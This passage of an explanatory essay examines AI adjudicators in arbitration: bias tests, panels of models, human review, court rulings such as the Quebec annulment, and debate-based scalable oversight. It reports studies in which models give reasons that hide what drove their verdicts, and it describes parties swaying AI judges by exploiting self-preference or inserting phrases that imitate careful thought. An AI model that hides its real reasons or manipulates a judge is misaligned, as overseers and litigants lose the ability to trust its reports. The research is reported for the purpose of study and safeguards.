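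The 99 Lemon disputes would be too few for that test. If a new version changed five verdicts, all in Lemon's favour, the exact test would give a p-value of 6.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. Six changed verdicts would give 3.1%. The test could therefore miss a shift that would affect about 500 customers in every 10,000. A service with thousands of old cases can run a much larger test, and should read the changed verdicts as well as count them.

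### Grounds for challenging a model

If a model's vendor is a party to the dispute or has a financial stake in the outcome, any party should be able to have the model replaced without proving that the tie affected anything.

Ast and colleagues would also allow a challenge when a model's known tendencies give reasonable grounds to suspect imbalance. A high win rate for firms shouldn't be enough to support a challenge, because firms may settle the complaints they expect to lose. It would be better evidence if the model ruled for firms much more often than other approved models do on the same disputes, or if its verdict on a legal question changed when the parties swapped roles.

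Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text, is a poor ground for replacing the model, because a party could create that ground deliberately by drafting its brief with the judging model and then objecting. Restating both briefs deals with the problem without letting a party force a replacement this way.

Parties should normally have to object to the AI adjudicator before they see the award, so that the loser can't use an objection to get a second attempt at the case. This is fair only if the service has already disclosed the model and its test results, and a party who discovers a hidden tie later should still be able to object. Someone outside the service should decide objections, because the service chose the model and would have to admit that it chose badly if it upheld one.

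## Whether written reasons and panels of several models correct bias

An AI adjudicator can lean towards one side even when neither party has grounds to challenge it. Courts have two general safeguards against this in human judges. Judges usually give written reasons, and several judges often sit together on difficult cases. Both safeguards can work even when nobody knows which irrelevant factor is influencing a judge.

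Written reasons have two purposes. Writing them is meant to make the judge decide more carefully, and reading them is meant to help a party or an appeal court spot a bad decision. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the theory behind the first purpose, that judges who have to write reasons think harder and, because others will hold them to account, follow the law more strictly. Reasons could serve one purpose but not the other, so each needs its own test.

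### Reasons written by human judges

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons reduces bias in serving Chinese judges, using material that made them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by the material than judges who decided immediately. In a second experiment, requiring judges to take time to think had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the writing. In a third, delegating the reasons reinforced the judges' biases. Some judges delegate their reasons to law clerks, and an arbitrator who signs an award drafted by a model delegates them to the model.

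Written reasons serve the second purpose poorly. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal left the general's character out of their reasons and wrote instead about policy and a precedent that had no detectable effect. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) studied judges in China, who may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Precedent seemed to influence these judges significantly, and they spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but they rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons. In both countries, judges gave the kind of reasons that their legal system accepts.

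*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) looked at how Chinese judges justify biased decisions. The judges interpreted legal standards strategically, stretched or narrowed a law's scope, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. All of these are ordinary legal work. An arbitrator who dislikes the café's owner could write that the email about the tiles was an instruction, and one who likes the owner could write that it was only an enquiry. A reader who saw just one of these awards would have no reason to suspect bias.

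### Reasons written by language models

If a language model has to name the winner before it writes its reasons, those reasons can't influence the verdict.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose between two texts and explain their choice. The researchers gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapped the labels to see whether the choice changed. The newer date made GPT-4o 30 percentage points more likely to choose an answer to a factual question, and made Claude 3 Haiku 71 points more likely to choose a short story. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its explanations.

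A model may also mention a factor that had little or no influence on its decision. When the labels gave the writers' ethnicity, Qwen3 235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only three points. Searching explanations for suspicious words would therefore produce false alarms as well as miss real bias.

Step-by-step reasoning can also hide what influenced a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions, and changed one detail of each application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision. Given two applications with identical finances,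 it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. The judges in Liu and Li's experiments also drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Arcuschin and colleagues discarded any factor that a model cited in more than 30% of these responses, so their results show that hidden influences exist but not how common they are. The hidden effects they found in hiring were also fairly small, about three to five points.

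Many current models produce long private reasoning before the answer that users see, and this reasoning is more revealing than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the private reasoning mentioned a misleading hint in 87.5% of cases and the visible answer in only 28.6%. An arbitration service could therefore learn something by keeping the private reasoning for its auditors, since the parties normally see only the award, but it couldn't rely on that record. The same paper cites an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers, and disclosed some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time. Newer designs may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier test found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, though the test used only one kind of hint.

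Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check without having used it. For example, in a dispute between an owner and a contractor, the contractor's well-known name might lead a model to look harder at a clause that helps the contractor. If the clause then settles the matter, the written reasons describe the last step accurately. This is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but the decision is still biased, because the owner would have won against a contractor with a different name.

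In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner listed unreliable explanations among the main obstacles to replacing human judges with AI. The problem is real, since GPT-4o's reasons left out the date, but it is a poor argument for preferring human judges, whose reasons left out the general's character.

### Whether reasoning first reduces bias

Making a model reason before it names a winner is the nearest equivalent to Liu's first experiment, and the results are mixed. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual questions, but that position, claims of authority, majority opinion and irrelevant details still swayed them. Phrases that imitate careful thought, such as "wait, let me think", also influenced the verdict when they appeared in the material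 being judged. A party could add such phrases to a submission, which is another reason to restate both sides in neutral prose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which compared models with their reasoning switched on and off, favours reasoning.

In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, some prompts included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote a short explanation before its verdict, changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce. Two decision models built from it, which write no explanation, changed 26 and 27. The decision models' extra training could also explain this difference, as it could for position bias. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation first and still had a strong position bias, so an explanation alone is not enough to prevent bias.

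Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model harder to sway either, since the most persuadable judge in Suttle and Lillis's trial was using it.

A service should still ask for the reasons before the verdict, since this takes almost no extra work and the reasons may then affect the verdict. The café adjudicator could decide what the contract requires, then what the email asked for, and only then who gets the $18,000.

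### What a well-reasoned award shows

A reader can check, for example, whether the clause an award quotes is in the contract, whether the appeal decision it cites exists, whether three days at $500 comes to $1,500, and whether it addresses the owner's best argument. An award that fails these checks deserves suspicion.

Sound written reasons show that a lawyer could defend a decision, but they are much weaker evidence that the decision was impartial. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave sound reasons for opposite answers to the same question. A well-reasoned award therefore doesn't show that the same party would have won under another name or with the statements in the other order.

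Good reasons can also reassure people without making the decision fairer. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, describes a study in which people who disliked a ruling accepted it more readily if it acknowledged that the losing side had a point. A language model can easily add such an acknowledgement to every award.

Written reasons are much more informative in pairs. If a service runs the café dispute in both orders and gets different winners, it can compare the two drafts. One might rely on the email being too vague to be a change order, and the other on the contract allowing informal approval. The comparison shows the arbitrator which question the model can't answer consistently. It requires running the dispute twice, so reasons add to such tests but can't replace them.

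### What a majority vote can remove

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. If the three always err in the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall in between, because some errors are random and others have a shared cause. In an invented example, one dispute in five contains something that tends to mislead all the models, such as an emotional plea. Each model is right in 40% of those disputes and 90% of the others, so its overall accuracy is again 80%. The models' errors are independent within each type of dispute.

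| Type of dispute | One model | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80 in 100) | 90% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| Misleading (20 in 100) | 40% | 35.2% | nearly 0% |
| All disputes | 80% | 84.8% | about 80% |

Voting removes random errors from the ordinary disputes. In the misleading ones, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so a vote makes the wrong answer more likely. A very large panel would be no more accurate overall than one model, and it would be wrong in nearly every misleading dispute. In those disputes, the party that the models' shared bias works against would lose the chance it had of winning through a single model's random error.

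### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

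A dispute usually has only two possible winners, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. What matters there is how often they go wrong in the same cases. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, the panel provides about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. This approximation describes how much the average vote varies by chance, and it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

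Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to when judging pairs of answers. On one benchmark, the correlation between the models was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

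The three models were right about 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, which was lower than the models' average of 71%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven developers. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On three other tasks, the best model beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A service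 can't be sure which model will be best, but it can test them on old cases before appointing a panel.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Giving extra weight to the more accurate models also barely helped. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which might improve a single judge, made the panel's errors slightly more alike and cut its accuracy to 69.2%.

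Kohli estimates that a similar panel of people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges. But this comparison favors people because it treats their majority view as the right answer, so it doesn't count mistakes that most of them share.

These experiments measured errors of every kind, but models also share specific biases. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five models from 2026 were biased against the better answer when it contained padding, so a panel of all five would be too. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every model's verdict and others changed almost none, so it hardly mattered which model was judging.

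The Lemon test suggests how a panel might rule in real disputes. Based on the published counts, a majority of the three models would have found for the consumer in four to seven of the 99 cases, so the panel would have ruled much like its two stricter members. If those two are wrong about the burden of proof, the panel's rulings would have repeated their error.

### One different judge on a panel of people

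In an experiment described in Engel's survey, panels of people also made fewer mistakes than individual judges, and counting votes was enough to achieve this. Discussion introduced no new bias, and it improved the decisions that panel members later made alone.

A panel member with a different background can change how the other members vote. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of three-judge panels in the US federal appeals courts. Women who claimed sex discrimination won more often when the panel included one woman than when it was all male. In voting rights cases, one Democrat or one African-American judge changed how the other two voted. In affirmative action cases, a judge's race influenced colleagues more than the judge's ideology did.

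Researchers call such a member a "counterjudge". According to Engel, having one on a panel tends to lead to more moderate decisions, and one explanation is that this judge raises a concern the majority can't ignore. The court studies show that a panel's make-up affects its decisions, but they don't show which panels decide correctly.

The experiments by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues only counted votes, so a model that found something the others had missed could not pass it on. A service could add a second round, in which each model reads the reasons on both sides and votes again. This round should use fresh copies of the models and leave out the names and the vote count. The models need both sides' reasons because many of them give way to an argument when they see no opposing one. It is unknown whether a second round would reproduce the effect of a counterjudge, and a persuasive but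 mistaken model could make the verdict worse.

### Choosing a panel and using its disagreements

A service should choose panel members by comparing their errors on the same set of disputes, since knowing which companies made the models is a poor guide to how alike they are. Very different models may also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on the first benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68%.

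A panel may be most useful for showing which cases are difficult. When Kohli's nine models all agreed on the main task, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A service could send split votes to a person, but with this panel it would have had to refer 68% of the items, and about one in eleven of the unanimous answers would still have been wrong. It might refer only close votes to keep the number manageable. It shouldn't describe a unanimous award to the parties as three or nine independent opinions.

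The panel also needs the same tests as a single adjudicator, including the order swap and the name swap, with each dispute counted once rather than once per model. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether a panel of ten models significantly preferred the better ones. On one category of questions, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while counting each pair once gave one in 52%.

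## Human review, appeal and the legal rules

When a person signs the award, the verdict of a model or a panel of models is only a draft. The signature protects the parties if that person notices a biased draft and changes it. Bias is hard to notice because a biased draft can be as well reasoned as a fair one.

### What people do with wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain, few of whom had any legal background, to judge three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the system's rating before giving their own, and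 the other judged first.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong one. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right rating, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. Chance could explain that smaller difference.

Few people adopted the wrong rating (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the advice first). Another 32 and 35 people, respectively, also missed the right answer, and they must have chosen "medium" because there were only three ratings. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. An arbitrator who is unsure about a draft decision has no middle option on who wins, and signing the draft is the easiest thing to do.

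In the two cases where the system was right, though, seeing its rating first helped. Of those who did, 63.2% got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Hiding the draft from the arbitrator altogether would therefore lose this benefit.

These were laypeople judging easy cases, but officials who use such systems at work also seem to rarely disagree with them. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials depart from its rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials accept the ratings without scrutiny, because most of the ratings may be low and correct.

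Other experiments found much less deference. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted reoffending, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the computer was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, warns that judges may distrust good advice as well as follow bad advice.

A human reviewer may also share the machine's bias, which makes them less likely to correct it. In another experiment cited by Agudo and colleagues, people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

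There is encouraging evidence from sitting judges about productivity, but little about bias. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training in how to use it, another received the assistant with only general training, and the third had no access. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly. But a party who lost because of their name could rarely know it, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence of impartiality.

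The training moved judges towards tasks such as improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. An arbitrator who reviews a complete draft award must do this harder kind of checking.

When judges decide a case before consulting a language model, the model can't influence the verdict, but it supplies good arguments for whatever bias they already had. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman's *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* cites a study of a Chinese court where judges chose the outcome and then had a language model justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so the judge could easily overlook errors in them.

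### The AI Arbitrator's last step

In the American Arbitration Association's process, the human arbitrator comments on the machine's analysis before receiving the draft award. Unless arbitrators have already reached a view from the parties' submissions, they see the machine's analysis before forming their own judgment, which was the less safe order in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues. Quinn Emanuel acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but predicts that they will be especially vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. This is a hope, and it will be less plausible once the process has produced thousands of awards.

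Even a conscientious reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose ten drafts in 100 name the wrong winner. The arbitrator corrects four of them but also overturns five of the 90 correct drafts, leaving 11 wrong awards instead of ten. If *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the arbitrator corrects, and *e* the share of correct drafts that the arbitrator overturns, then

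share of wrong awards = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

Review helps only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*e*. When one draft in ten is wrong, the arbitrator has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong draft as a correct one. The overall rate of changes in the example, nine drafts in 100, looks like careful work but doesn't show whether the arbitrator meets this condition.

A service could measure how much the model's draft influences arbitrators without knowing the right answer. It would take old disputes in which the model's verdict changes with the order of the parties, and keep the draft for each side. It would then randomly give half of a group of arbitrators one draft and half the other. Suppose 85% of those who receive the draft favoring the contractor rule for the contractor, and 30% of those who receive the draft favoring the owner do. The difference is 55 percentage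 points. Without human review it would be 100, so review has corrected less than half of the order effect. No arbitral institution appears to have published such a test.

In live cases, the arbitrator could write a short provisional decision from the parties' submissions before opening the AI's analysis. The results from Spain suggest this won't be enough, because people abandoned correct judgments once they saw wrong advice. The arbitrator should also have to say which document or argument prompted any change of mind. If the arbitrator can't name one, a second arbitrator could decide the case without seeing the draft. This would use up some of the time the AI saves.

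### Removing an arbitrator or annulling an award

A party that loses an arbitration usually can't appeal on the merits unless both sides agreed to it. It can still challenge the arbitrator while the case is running, or ask a court to annul the award afterwards. Many countries base their arbitration law on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that allows a challenge when circumstances give rise to "justifiable doubts" about an arbitrator's impartiality or independence. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court annul an award for "evident partiality", corruption or misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded their powers. Courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, according to David Horton, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government.

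Both standards were made for people, whose ties and past conduct can give grounds for suspicion. Law360's *Justices Asked To Clarify Arbitrator Bias Vacatur Rule* describes a typical example, a petition to the US Supreme Court about an arbitrator who hadn't disclosed a censure over improper campaign contributions. A language model has no such history, but tests such as swapping the order of the parties' cases can reveal its bias.

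If the café owner could show that the verdict changes with the order of the statements, that would be more direct evidence of partiality than litigants normally have against a human arbitrator. The "justifiable doubts" standard is broad enough to cover it, at least if the court accepts that a slanted draft casts doubt on the person who relied on it. The "evident partiality" standard fits less well, because the American statute refers to partiality "in the arbitrators". The arbitrator is the person who signed, who may have been neutral and trusted the draft.

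An arbitrator's exceeding their powers is a better ground for challenging an award when the arbitrator secretly let a machine decide, but a poor fit when the parties consented to the machine's preliminary decision, as they do under the American Arbitration Association's rules.

Another common ground is that the arbitration departed from the procedure the parties had agreed. This ground is more promising because the parties can set the procedure. If the rules required the service to run every dispute in both orders and refer conflicting results to a fresh arbitrator, a party could ask a court to annul an award made without that test. The court would only have to check whether the test took place, without deciding whether a machine can be partial.

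The challenger also needs a court that will hear the case. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the allegation. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 that federal courts otherwise require in cases between citizens of different states. The café's $18,000 dispute is also below that amount, so the owner would probably have to go to a state court.

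### The Quebec ruling on delegation to AI

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitral award over the use of AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

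Osman, a company that provides residential care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for places it had made available. The authority confirmed its refusal to pay in November 2021. Under the governing agreement, Osman had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but its association sent one only in August 2024. The arbitrator held a half-day hearing on the delay and dismissed the claim as too late.

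In his own reasoning, the arbitrator relied on one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the decisions and the award didn't exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

Justice Martin Sheehan first rejected the argument that the 90-day limit made the award contrary to public policy. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar clauses, and a court hearing an annulment request may not re-examine the merits. Sheehan annulled the award anyway, because the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure.

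The parties picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and could expect that person to decide. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because someone who tries to justify a first impression may find that it is wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential. They may use clerks and research tools, but they can't hand over the decision.

The court inferred on the balance of probabilities that AI had written the award, since every authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious, although no expert had testified to this. It concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. A party could reasonably believe that proper checking would have made him reconsider, so the breach had probably affected the outcome. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Commentary on the case as late as September mentions no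 appeal.

Invented citations don't necessarily show that the arbitrator delegated the decision. He might have made up his own mind and then asked a chatbot for authorities, much as the judges in the Chinese study did. The court's point about checking is stronger, because it holds whether or not he delegated the decision. An arbitrator who never reads the authorities can't learn from them that the first impression was wrong.

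The court limited its ruling to serious breaches. An award isn't automatically set aside because it contains a false reference or was drafted with some help from AI. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes the rule as allowing assistance but not delegation, and notes that the court treated human secretaries and clerks in the same way.

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award as an arbitrator's assistant in 1999. The losing party objected, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to an assistant and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. By that reasoning, the parties' consent would protect an award drafted by the AI Arbitrator, but it wouldn't excuse a human arbitrator who signed it without thinking.

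In a full appeal, the higher court can decide the question for itself. Milo also describes *FJL v TGO*, a South African dispute over two children's schooling. An acting judge's judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including a case that didn't exist. The three appeal judges still reached the same result. One of the appeal judges referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers, without finding that AI had been involved.

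In the Quebec case, nobody alleged that the AI favoured the health authority. False citations exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI, but the court would have found nothing wrong with an award that had genuine citations and a hidden bias towards one side. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* also raises the problem of how to detect overreliance on AI without such obvious errors.

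### Rules in force and on the way

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, which includes systems that draft binding awards. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that only schedule hearings. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, July 2026).

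Providers will have to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This should cover gender and ethnic bias, but it doesn't clearly cover bias towards claimants or towards whichever side the model reads first. The Act also requires accuracy, event logs and human oversight. It doesn't require providers to test whether swapping the order of the parties' submissions changes the result, or to run any other specific test for bias between parties.

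The EU AI Act's safeguard against overreliance is also modest. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points to Article 14(4)(b), which is meant to help the people overseeing a system remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It is easier to document that reviewers are aware of this tendency than that they judge independently, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often they correct a wrong draft.

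India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls the 57 regulations the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses. The draft requires AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and makes the human decision-maker alone accountable. It covers courts but not private arbitration. The blog post doesn't mention any requirement to test AI for bias between parties. In a judgment on 2 July, the Supreme Court condemned two company law tribunals for treating material invented by AI as precedent.

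Arbitral bodies rely mostly on guidance. The American Arbitration Association tells arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and disclose their use of AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center also have guidelines. According to *Beyond the Courtroom*, all three bodies describe only in general terms where assistance ends and adjudication begins. Neither source mentions a duty to test for bias between parties.

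In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law. A ban on delegation wouldn't test for bias, since an arbitrator can exercise independent judgment and still be swayed by a slanted draft.

### What an appeal body needs to audit a decision

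Many courts will annul an award for a procedural defect only if the defect was serious or affected the result. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that some require the challenger to show that the outcome would have been different without the defect. Showing this is guesswork when the arbitrator is human, but if the arbitrator is a model, an appeal body can rerun the case without the defect, provided the service has kept the right records.

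Ordinary chatbots produce poor records of their outputs. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked several of them whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the exercise was poorly documented and less robust than it looked. A chat window shows one answer, so the user can't see how much the answers vary. Nielsen and colleagues recommend tools that save, repeat and compare a model's outputs.

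The appeal body first needs the exact text that the model received at every stage, including the instructions, the summaries, any deletions and anything the software retrieved. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* found that the recorded outcomes of retrieved cases and the facts of those cases pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. The appeal body could not detect either effect from a log that recorded only the number of precedents retrieved.

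The record also has to identify the exact model version. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of verdicts, depending on which MiniMax release was used. The record should also include the settings, including the temperature and how much the model could reason before answering.

Then the appeal body needs repeated runs. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper on using models to interpret contracts, criticises earlier work for reporting how widely a model's answers spread but not how often the verdict flips, which is what matters to a losing party. If the contractor wins all of 20 identical runs, the owner's true chance of winning a run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 runs in each order, the appeal body would know each win rate to within about ten percentage points. Those 200 runs would cost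 about $1,400 at the $7 per run assumed earlier for an expensive model, so a service might start with 20 and continue only if the verdicts differ.

The service should fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result. Otherwise it could stop as soon as the verdict suited it. The new runs must also leave out the original award. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites research in which an earlier score for the same item pulled an AI judge's score towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that people who deploy AI judges tend to assume each judgment is independent of earlier ones.

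In Quebec, a party has three months to request annulment, and a vendor could withdraw a model within that time. The service should either secure access to the model until the deadline has passed and any court case has ended, or do the repeated runs before it issues the award.

Finally, the record should include the arbitrator's provisional decision and every change to the draft. Without these documents, an appeal body could establish that the model was biased but not whether the arbitrator had corrected the bias. Keeping them is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality of deliberations, which the Quebec court treated as a reason against delegation. The parties could agree beforehand that the service will seal the documents and open them only for an appeal body.

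## AI judges in the oversight of other AI systems

AI developers also use models to judge between two sides, usually answers or arguments that other models wrote. A new model may produce a proof or a program that few people can check, or more text than anyone has time to read. The developer can ask a second model which of two answers is better, then train the new model to give more answers like the one chosen. The judge is often less capable than the model it judges, because a company may have only older or smaller models to check its best one. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight.

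### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate between two models to help a weak judge. Both models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

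Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the first debater, Alice, says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about ten splits she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

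Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle a very large class of problems by hearing two AI systems debate, including many it could not work through alone. The proof treats the judge as an algorithm that makes no mistakes, so it doesn't cover a judge who prefers the first speaker. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels.

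### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Early tests of debate with people, which lasted one or two rounds, found no significant benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported more success with longer debates in which the debaters quoted evidence and the judge could ask questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, and software checked their quotations. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half of the time, the figures were 54% and 78%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive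 single advisers made it less accurate.

Copies of the same model argued both sides, so neither side had a more skilful advocate, and any remaining advantage came from the answer a side defended.

Much of debate's benefit came from the debaters having access to a story the judge could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. But when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When the single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found its wrong choices as convincing as its right ones. Judges were better at noticing wrong choices in debate.

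Newer experiments suggest that the judge's ability matters a great deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it. In three of five combinations of models, hearing the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge, which approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only the proposer. It did not help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

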